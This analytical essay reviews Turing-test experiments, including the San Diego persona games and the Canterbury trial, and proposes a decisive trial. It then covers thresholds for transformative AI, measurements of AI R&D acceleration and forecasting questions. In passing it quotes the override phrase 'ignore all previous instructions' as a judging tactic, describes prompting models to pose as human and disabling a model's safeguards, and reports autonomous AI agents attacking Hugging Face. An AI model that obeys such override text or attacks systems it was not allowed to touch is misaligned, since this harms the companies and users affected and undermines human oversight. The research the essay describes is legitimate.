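Experiments can measure how often judges identify a machine, and no one has to list in advance the signs that give it away. Two recent experiments got very different results. In one, judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games. In the other, judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The experiments differed in the model, its instructions and the time allowed, and neither recruited expert judges.

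### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Chen and colleagues cite the 73% figure in arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported it from a set of five-minute games. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a set of 15-minute games.

Each judge chatted with a machine and a human foil at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Everyone played eight games, four as judge and four as foil. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. A typical conversation had eight messages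 in just over four minutes, so the judge saw only about four replies each from the machine and the foil.

The language models received one of two prompts. The bare prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included the 1960s program ELIZA as a check, because judges who could not recognize ELIZA as a program were probably not paying attention.

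| Machine | Prompt | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with Prolific workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Bare | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Bare | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Bare | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators guessed at random, every machine would have a win rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below that, and both models passed with the persona. A small sample makes this standard easier to meet. GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt won only 42% of its 76 games against Prolific workers, but that was not significantly below 50%. This problem does not affect the 73% win rate, since it is well above 50% and the result held in both groups.

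A win rate of 73% also means that the judges could, in a sense, tell GPT-4.5 from a person but drew the wrong conclusion, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing each participant with their own idea of a human, which GPT-4.5 matched better than many humans did. They suggest that the foils might have done equally well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. An expert who had learnt that shy, slangy participants were usually machines could have used that to identify GPT-4.5, at least until someone changed the persona.

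### Which questions worked

Most judges did not test the machine very hard. They made small talk about the other participant's day, job or personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's interrogator does, in only 12%.

The most successful judges typed random letters or nonsense words, or tried "jailbreaks", messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. This fits Turney's reply to French, because models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as falling in love and feeling the wind on one's face.

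Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing style or the flow of the conversation. They were most often correct when they cited how a participant handled questions or what the participant did not know. As with Turing's arithmetic example, knowing too much could suggest that a participant was a machine. One judge picked the human because that participant did not know something "any AI should know".

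Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so carelessness alone does not explain its 23% win rate. These judges knew what a modern assistant sounds like, and ELIZA did not sound like one. The same machine could therefore get a different win rate as people's expectations of AI change.

The undergraduates identified the machines more often than the Prolific workers did, with almost every kind of question. Sharing a campus with the foils may have helped, since they could ask about local slang or places to have lunch. How much judges said they knew about language models, and how often they used chatbots, did not consistently predict their accuracy. That is a reason to doubt that everyday familiarity helps much, but experts might still do better, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may never have looked for ways to make it fail.

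### What the persona changed

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% with the bare prompt, which also told it to convince the judge that it was human. Bergen told Neuroscience News, in *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, that the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A person had worked that out for them in the persona prompt. Jones said in UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from people.

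Jones and Bergen defend the persona against the objection that it is just a trick, since slang and lower-case typing have nothing to do with intelligence. They argue that a superficial fault can make a machine lose, but superficial tricks alone cannot make it win, because it has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with. This is convincing for tricks that merely win sympathy, since that person can win sympathy too, but less so for tricks that exploit what judges expect of AI. If most judges think that AI is polite and formal, a machine can gain a good deal just by being neither.

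The size of the change matters when comparing models, because an experiment measures a model and a prompt together. If a team spends an afternoon on the prompt and the machine loses, a better prompt might have reversed the result.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Five minutes is very little time for two conversations. Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes with 205 Prolific workers. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

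GPT-5 won 59% of its games, only marginally above chance in the statistical analysis. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. A typical conversation now had 22 messages, about 11 from each participant. At that pace, the judge would get about 88 replies from each in a two-hour game.

LLaMa-3.1 is a better guide than GPT-5 to the effect of the extra time, because it was tested at both lengths with the same persona and against people from the same website. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 does not isolate that effect, because they are different models. LLaMa-3.1's win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games. With about 150 games of each length, the drop could easily be chance, or it could have other causes, such as judges having grown more familiar with AI in the meantime. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, but they still did no better than guessing.

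### Thirty-six out of thirty-seven

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could in an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one connected to the machine and the other to a human foil in a different room. With no time limit, the judge decided when to put a sticky note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. Each person took part in only one game, after practising on a dummy chatbot. Since Turing did not want experts, the team excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

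The judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of the 37 games. They took about 14 minutes on average, and hardly any decided within five minutes.

The team also played Turing's original game 37 times, with a man trying to pass as a woman. The judges were right 16 times, giving the men a win rate of 57%, and the games lasted 24 minutes on average. On Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine has to match this win rate. To do so, GPT-4-Turbo would have had to fool about 21 judges, but it fooled one.

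Newer models do better against the same benchmark. GPT-5's 59% and LLaMa-3.1's 56% in the 15-minute games are close to the men's 57%, and GPT-4.5's 73% is well above it. The comparison is rough because the participants and settings differed, but it suggests that using Copeland's standard instead of a simple 50% threshold would not much change the conclusions from these experiments.

### Why the two results differ

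Temtsin and colleagues attribute the machines' advantage to the time limit. A short limit may push judges towards simple questions, and a machine can use up the time with long replies. The researchers point out that the 15-minute win rates were closer to 50% than GPT-4.5's had been, and ask whether the advantage would disappear with no limit.

Time probably explains some but not most of the difference. The Canterbury judges took 14 minutes on average and were right 97% of the time, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges had 15 minutes and were right 41% of the time against GPT-5. The Canterbury team also found no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy. This is only weak evidence against time as an explanation, since the judges decided when to stop and a long game may only mean that the choice was hard.

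The prompt is a more promising explanation. The Canterbury prompt included instructions for GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student, deny being a robot, and reply in up to two sentences of "formal language" with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation. Few students combine formal language with so many mistakes when they chat. The prompt also included an instruction to "make a time delay" before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have revealed that they came from a machine.

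Weak instructions were enough to make a similar model do badly in the San Diego experiment, where GPT-4o with the bare prompt won only 17% of its five-minute games against undergraduates. The Canterbury result was lower still, at 3%, and the longer games, supervised rooms and practice session there may explain the difference.

Other trials fit this explanation. In an earlier experiment by Jones and other colleagues, each judge talked to a single participant. With a persona in the prompt, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and GPT-4o in 77%. So models of the GPT-4 family could do well when told how to behave, although this two-player format is easier for the machine. In Restrepo Echavarría's trial of ChatGPT-4, which used seven-minute games with three players, judges caught the machine in nine games out of ten. About 1.5 million people played the online game *Human or Not?*, and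 they identified the chatbots 60% of the time after two-minute chats.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result might extend to other language models, because progress has become incremental. But with the same bare prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, so the choice of model matters. A fairer test of their view would be to run GPT-5 with the San Diego persona in the Canterbury laboratory. If the judges still caught it almost every time, the setting would have to be the main cause. If it won half of its games, the original result would mainly reflect GPT-4-Turbo and its prompt.

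### Readers, questioners and simple programs

The largest body of evidence comes from tests in which the judge asks no questions. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges for *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*. Their 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes three language tasks (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three visual ones. In a typical test, the judge saw one finished answer and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it.

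In the conversation task, judges read exchanges of up to 24 messages between two speakers. They correctly identified human speakers 66% of the time and machine speakers 47% of the time. Their average of 57% was slightly better than guessing, but they mistook machines for people more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same kind of material to simple classifiers.

| Task | Judge | Humans recognised | Machines recognised |
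|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | People | 67% | 46% |
| Image captions | Classifier | 72% | 83% |
| Conversation | People, reading the exchange | 66% | 47% |
| Conversation | Classifier, reading one sentence | 65% | 67% |

The classifier was better than human judges at telling machines from people in conversation, even though it saw only one sentence at a time. It also relied on different cues. Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, was the easiest machine for the classifier to detect but the hardest for human judges. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, the judges called the speakers human 67% of the time.

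However, much of the classifier's advantage came from having seen many examples from the same machines. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on only 16 examples, the same number that human judges had practised on with feedback, it judged conversations about as well as they did. When tested on machines it had not trained on, it did slightly worse than people.

The study also included 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons of experts with non-experts, and it supports the idea that expertise helps. But the experts were reading finished text, so they could not use their knowledge of models' weaknesses to choose questions. Ordinary judges improved only slightly after practice with feedback, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

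Zhang and colleagues also ran a small live trial. Judges typed questions into a phone app, and a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo each replied. The judges were right in all ten conversations, which averaged only 2.5 exchanges. In three of the ten, the human was trying to pass as a machine, so only seven tested whether the machine could pass as human. Seven conversations are too few to measure the judges' accuracy precisely. Judges who were right only 65% of the time would get all seven right about one time in 20.

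GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety training could also make it announce that it was an AI when a judge asked a personal or dangerous question. The team therefore ran 188 more trials with LLaMA-3-70B after disabling its safeguards. Judges now made mistakes in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but they caught the machine more often as conversations got longer. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that longer questioning helps judges, although eight exchanges is a very short conversation.

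### Does better imitation mean more ability?

Zhang and colleagues report that a model's ability to imitate people correlated only minimally with its scores on ordinary performance measures. If that holds generally, forecasters could learn little from a rising win rate about how capable AI is becoming.

The evidence for this claim comes only from image captioning, where the standard measures, BLEU and CIDEr, score a caption by how closely its wording matches captions written by people. One model, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, but BLIP was better at fooling the judges. This shows that a good caption is not necessarily a human-looking one, but it does not show that imitation is unrelated to the ability to reason, write software or run a business, because BLEU and CIDEr do not measure those abilities.

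Jones and Bergen's results are more relevant here, although they did not set out to measure this. GPT-4o with the bare prompt did no better than ELIZA, a program about sixty years older, so their win rates did not reflect the progress AI had made in between. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at law or programming.

These examples all come from short games with casual judges. An expert judge with two hours could ask questions that need more ability to answer, and ELIZA would soon fail. Success at imitating a human might therefore track a model's ability more closely in a long adversarial test than in a five-minute chat. Nobody can check this until someone runs long tests on several models of different ability.

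### How far the trials are from a long, informed, adversarial test

The table lists the trials in which a machine tried to pass as human in conversation. The percentages in brackets give each trial's length as a share of the two hours that the Metaculus definition requires. A dash marks a detail missing from later summaries of the trial.

| Trial | Machine | Length | Judges | Paid for accuracy? | Result |
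|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* | Several chatbots | 2 minutes (2%) | The public | – | Judges right 60% of the time |
| Two-player games | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 5 minutes (4%) | Students and Prolific workers | – | Judged human in 54% and 77% of games |
| Ten-game trial | ChatGPT-4 | 7 minutes (6%) | – | – | Won 1 game out of 10 |
| San Diego experiment | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes (4%) | Students and Prolific workers | No | Won 73% of 254 games |
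| Longer replication | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes (13%) | Prolific workers | No | Won 59% of 150 games |
| Canterbury experiment | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit; average 14 minutes (12%) | Non-experts | None reported | Won 1 game out of 37 |
| Recorded conversations | Several models | Up to 24 messages, no questions | Mostly non-experts | None reported | Machines recognised 47% of the time |
| Phone app | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.5 exchanges on average | Study participants | None reported | Won none of 10 games |
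| Phone app, second model | LLaMA-3-70B | Varied | Study participants | None reported | Fooled some judges in short conversations |

None of these experiments was a long, informed, adversarial test. The longest fixed time limit was an eighth of the required time, and the only judges chosen for their knowledge of AI could not ask questions. Human foils were usually told to persuade the judge that they were human, but they were ordinary volunteers with nothing at stake, not experts who knew what a machine would get wrong.

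Jones and Bergen's paper, published in May 2026, still listed tests lasting an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for accuracy as future work. The models they had tested were by then well behind the best available. The experiments so far therefore don't show whether a current model would pass a long, informed, adversarial test. An expert might catch it in ten minutes or might not catch it at all.

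### A decisive trial

The experiments so far suggest how to run a trial that people on both sides would accept. The organisers would have to prepare the machine first, because a poorly prepared model can lose for uninteresting reasons. They could give a separate team several months to test personas and remove habits that reveal the machine, and pay the team a bonus for every game the machine won. Experts who helped the team would not be allowed to serve on the final panel.

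People's own reports of how well they knew language models did not predict their accuracy, so self-reports are a poor way to choose judges. A better method would be to let candidates practise with feedback, then admit those who could reliably identify an older model with a good persona. Every judge would know the common jailbreaks and have time to invent new ones. The organisers would have to decide in advance whether judges could run the replies through a detection program.

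Judges should earn substantially more for a correct verdict, and foils should earn more when the judge recognises them as human. The foils would have the same training as the judges.

To keep the judges blind, all messages should pass through the same software, with the same length limits and with delays that match human typing. Staff who talk to the judges should not know which participant is the machine. The Canterbury arrangement of separate, supervised rooms is better than an online study because nobody can secretly ask a chatbot for help or confer with another participant. The machine should have no connection to the outside.

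Using a single foil in each game would make 50% the natural standard and avoid the Metaculus rule's leniency with larger groups. The number of games also matters, because a machine with a true win rate of 30% would still win at least half the games in about 15% of ten-game trials. In a trial of 200 games, 92 or more wins would show with reasonable confidence that the machine's true win rate was above 40%. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would win at least 92 games nearly nine times out of ten.

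Forty judges could play five two-hour games each. The judges and foils would work 800 hours in total, which would cost $160,000 at $200 an hour, before bonuses and the cost of preparing the machine. A few extra games with an older model, mixed in without the judges' knowledge, would show whether they were still paying attention.

The organisers could also settle the argument about game length by asking each judge for sealed provisional verdicts after 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes and a final one after two hours. The judges, the machine and the prompt would be the same at every length. If the machine's win rate fell from 70% after five minutes to 10% after two hours, Temtsin and colleagues would be right that short games overstate machines' abilities. If it stayed near 50%, the extra time would not have helped even patient experts.

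## What AI has done without a recorded pass

A decisive trial could date the first pass, but the gap between that pass and AI's transformative effects also depends on when those effects arrive. If they had arrived by late 2026, with no long, informed, adversarial pass on record, Sempere would seem to have been right about the order of events. Whether they have arrived depends on how large an effect must be to count as transformative.

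### Thresholds for a transformation

The best-known threshold is economic. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives annual growth in gross world product to about 20–30%, roughly ten times the usual rate. The world economy takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year, but less than three years at 30%.

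*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery doesn't count as a transformation. If a war cut world output by 40% and output grew by 40% the next year, it would still be 16% below its old peak.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus definition of the long adversarial test, proposed applying the same 130% rule to the world's energy use. This would detect a transformation that did not show up in economic statistics, including one in which AI took resources for its own purposes while the human economy collapsed. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, so a 30% rise in one year would roughly equal the demand of several thousand one-gigawatt data centres.

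A third threshold is the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to automate it completely, and a weaker version would be for AI to do most of it. This automation would lead to wider change more than it would itself change how people live, so it could come years before either of the other two thresholds.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a less demanding standard, under which AI would be transformative if it doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. The rate of technological progress could double without pushing economic growth anywhere near 30%.

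### Longer tasks and harder measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

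Naam's critical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes METR's 80% time horizon as rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the models that produced this rise have never taken a Turing test.

However, METR now considers any time horizon measured above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. The choice of tasks also substantially affects estimates of shorter horizons. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

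The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models have almost certainly improved, but these problems make it hard to measure how fast.

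*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's results on longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judge in a Turing test could ask a participant to do this, but it would be a poor way to identify the AI because many human foils would also do it badly.

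AI systems have also done harm without passing as human. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents. In July, for instance, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can break into a server without convincing anyone that it is human. These incidents are evidence of dangerous ability, but they did not bring the world close to any of the thresholds.

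### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI risk, extrapolated the data and estimated that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

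The share that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the research is going. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the speed-up, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Six weeks earlier, according to thezvi, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

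METR's answer depends heavily on its method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, since companies spend money on staff and experiments as well as training compute. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

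Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. This need not contradict a doubling of the overall pace. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the steps in a project and no faster at the rest, the project would take about half as long. Making them 100 times as fast at the same steps would hardly help further, because the other 45% would still take as long as before.

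OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

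Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He calculates that if agents must succeed 80% of the time, they could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's. An agent that succeeds at nearly half of three-hour tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if mistakes are easy to spot, but it cannot replace the researcher, who has to check the work and redo the tasks it failed.

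Cotra, who now works at METR, believes that Anthropic has passed its early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had passed it, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. However, the threshold concerns the pace of research, and people can double their pace with a good assistant. METR was told that the gains came mainly from assistance, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

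### Revenue and the world economy

Customer spending on these systems is growing quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He argues that the systems are probably worth more to customers than they pay, because competition from freely available models keeps prices down.

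Growth rates like these can mislead about the size of the effect. If the developers' revenue had reached $200 billion a year, it would be less than 0.2% of world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. Growth of 30% would require an extra $36 trillion in a single year. Revenue would reach that amount in two and a half years if it kept growing 8-fold every year, or in about four and a half at the 2024 rate. Neither is a forecast, because customers would have to spend nearly a third of today's world output on AI. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to output. Some of it replaces spending on other things, but a company that pays $1,000 for software may gain $10,000 from it.

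The AI companies' own use of their products is better evidence of value than revenue alone. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build AI for a living, but their size suggests that the researchers find the agents valuable.

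| Threshold | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| World output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | Far off |
| World energy use exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | Far off |
| AI does most AI research | Not reached, but much closer than in 2025 |
| The global rate of technological progress doubles | No evidence of this, although one company's progress on AI may have doubled |
| Half of all people become permanently unemployable | Far off |

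The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Sempere's. AI has produced substantial economic and research value without a recorded pass of a long, informed, adversarial test, but it has not yet transformed the world by any of these standards. Such a pass could still come before or after that transformation.

### A missing pass or a missing trial

There may be no recorded pass because machines still can't pass, or because nobody has tested a machine that could. No one has published an adversarial Turing test of a current model.

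The lack of a recorded pass is strong evidence against current models only if a capable one would probably have been tested and its pass reported. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that some current model could pass. If a capable model would have had a 90% chance of being tested and reported by now, the lack of a report should lower your estimate to about 9%. If that chance was only 10%, your estimate should fall only to about 47%. The second case is closer to the truth, because such a trial takes a lot of work and nobody has had much reason to pay for one.

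The same problem affects the recorded order of events. If a model became able to pass in 2026, AI transformed the economy in 2028, and nobody organised a proper trial until 2029, the official record would put the transformation a year before the pass, although the ability came two years before the transformation. A forecaster who later used the record to test Sempere's argument would count this case in its favour. The Metaculus question would resolve to 2029, while Manifold's could resolve to 2026 if people could establish that date afterwards.

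Testing old models later would help if their developers had kept them, but it would not fully establish when AI could first have passed. Judges in 2029 would know more about the models of 2026 than anyone did in 2026, so a model that could have fooled the best judges of its own time might not fool later ones.

### What the three views predicted

Valuable AI that cannot pass is compatible with the view that a pass would mark human-level general ability, since passing was meant to be sufficient for that ability, not necessary. The uneven results are harder to reconcile with this view. Dennett's quick probe relies on abilities going together, but agents that can do hours of programming still fail to design one useful evaluation. If a current model passed a long adversarial test despite these weaknesses, that would cast doubt on the inference from a pass to general ability, whereas expert judges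 catching it because of them would support the test. Recorded tests do not yet show which would happen.

On Sempere's view, AI would become more and more useful while people could still identify it. AI has become more useful, but whether people can still identify current models in long conversations is untested. The transformation has not arrived either, so his view has not yet faced a hard test. A trial showing now that experts could no longer detect the best models would weaken his view, because the pass would have come before the transformation.

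The view that a machine could pass and change little can't be tested without a recorded pass, but its argument that AI diffuses slowly can be, and the evidence so far is mixed. World output has not taken off, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' difficulties with open-ended tasks. But AI companies have adopted AI very quickly in their own work, as the AI Futures Project predicted when it argued that the most aggressive adopters would set the pace. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident that it had found them all. If the acceleration continues and spreads beyond the laboratories, the claim that diffusion will take decades will be much harder to defend.

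## How well the test works as a forecasting target

People have forecast a pass even though none has been recorded. Their forecasts help to date the transformation only if the forecasting questions track what machines can do and the time from a pass to the transformation is fairly predictable, and there are reasons to doubt both.

### Forecasts that rest on the test

The most direct forecast comes from Barnett's Metaculus question on the long, informed, adversarial test. The median forecast, the date by which a pass is as likely as not, was July 2028 when Manifold opened a market on a similar test, according to that market's description. The median later moved to March 2029, then to April 2029 in September 2025 and May 2029 in October 2025. By then 175 people had answered the question, about a tenth as many as had answered Metaculus's questions on general AI.

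Barnett also wrote an earlier question about the Long Bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). In October 2025, its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance, below the 88 per cent Metaculus showed when Manifold's market opened.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, forecasters on the adversarial test thought a pass 50 per cent likely by May 2029 and 75 per cent likely by October 2033, which implies a chance of about 55 per cent before 2030. That is 30 points lower than for the Long Bet, although both tests last two hours. The gap may exist because the Long Bet does not require expert judges and its two sides have a reason to hold a trial before the deadline, while nobody has promised to hold the adversarial test. The two groups of forecasters may also disagree. A newspaper could describe either number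 as the chance that AI will pass the Turing test by 2030.

| Forecast | Estimate | Date of estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass of the long, informed, adversarial test | Median May 2029 | October 2025 | 175 |
| A pass in the Long Bet before 2030 | 85% | October 2025 | 525 |
| Parity between humans and machines in another adversarial test before 2040 | 96% | October 2025 | About 2,700 |
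| First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 | October 2026 | About 1,800 |
| First "general" AI | Median November 2030 | October 2026 | About 1,900 |
| AGI as Samotsvety defines it | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 | January 2023 | 8 |

The Samotsvety estimates are the oldest in the table and come from the fewest forecasters. The eight forecasters' own 50 per cent dates ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Samotsvety points out that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, so it is weak evidence of the group's skill at forecasting decades ahead. The group had also recently raised its estimate from its previous public forecast, which gave AGI a 32 per cent chance within 20 years. It attributed the increase partly to more time thinking about the arguments and partly to its members' experience with the latest systems.

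### The last criterion sets the date

The two Metaculus questions on general AI combine a Turing test with other criteria, and a single system must satisfy all of them. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires the system to pass a Turing test of the Loebner silver type and score at least 90 per cent on a test such as Winogrande, which checks whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The system must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An earlier wording, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, describes the criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person.

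A question of this kind resolves only when a system meets the last criterion. Suppose that by some date three of the criteria are each 95 per cent likely to be within a system's reach, and the Turing test is 50 per cent likely. If the four are independent, the chance that a system meets them all is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43.

The chance of meeting all the criteria could be as high as 50 per cent if any system that passed the Turing test also met the other criteria, or as low as 35 per cent if no two criteria failed together. If the criteria were independent, there would be a 57 per cent chance that the question was still open, and the Turing test would be among the unmet criteria in seven out of eight such cases. The median forecast for weakly general AI would then be close to a forecast of when a system will pass the Turing test.

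*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* also treats the adversarial criterion as the hardest of the four. Developers can train a system for a fixed exam, but a judge can drop the questions that last year's machines learnt to answer and look for new ones.

But the silver medal only required a program to fool half the judges, and GPT-4.5 fooled more than half in San Diego. The medal didn't require experts or a two-hour conversation. Someone could therefore argue that a machine has already met the supposedly hardest criterion. How hard that criterion is depends on how strictly Metaculus interprets "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".

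Readers easily overlook the criteria. In March 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied that people were forecasting when a system would meet specific criteria, not when weak AGI would arrive.

His point may explain an oddity in the forecasts of October 2026. Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28 months later, or about January 2030, yet they did not expect the first general AI until November 2030. A year earlier, the mismatch was nearly three years. This order is odd because a superintelligent system ought to be able to do whatever a general one can. Medians from different groups need not add up, and adding the medians of forecasts with long tails usually gives too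 early a date. But the general AI question also requires a two-hour adversarial test and a robot that can assemble a model car, so forecasters may have expected superintelligence to arrive before any system had met those requirements.

### Why the median moved later, then earlier

The median forecast for weakly general AI has never been very stable. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then, about a year later, to January 2026. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. The table shows more recent medians.

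| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
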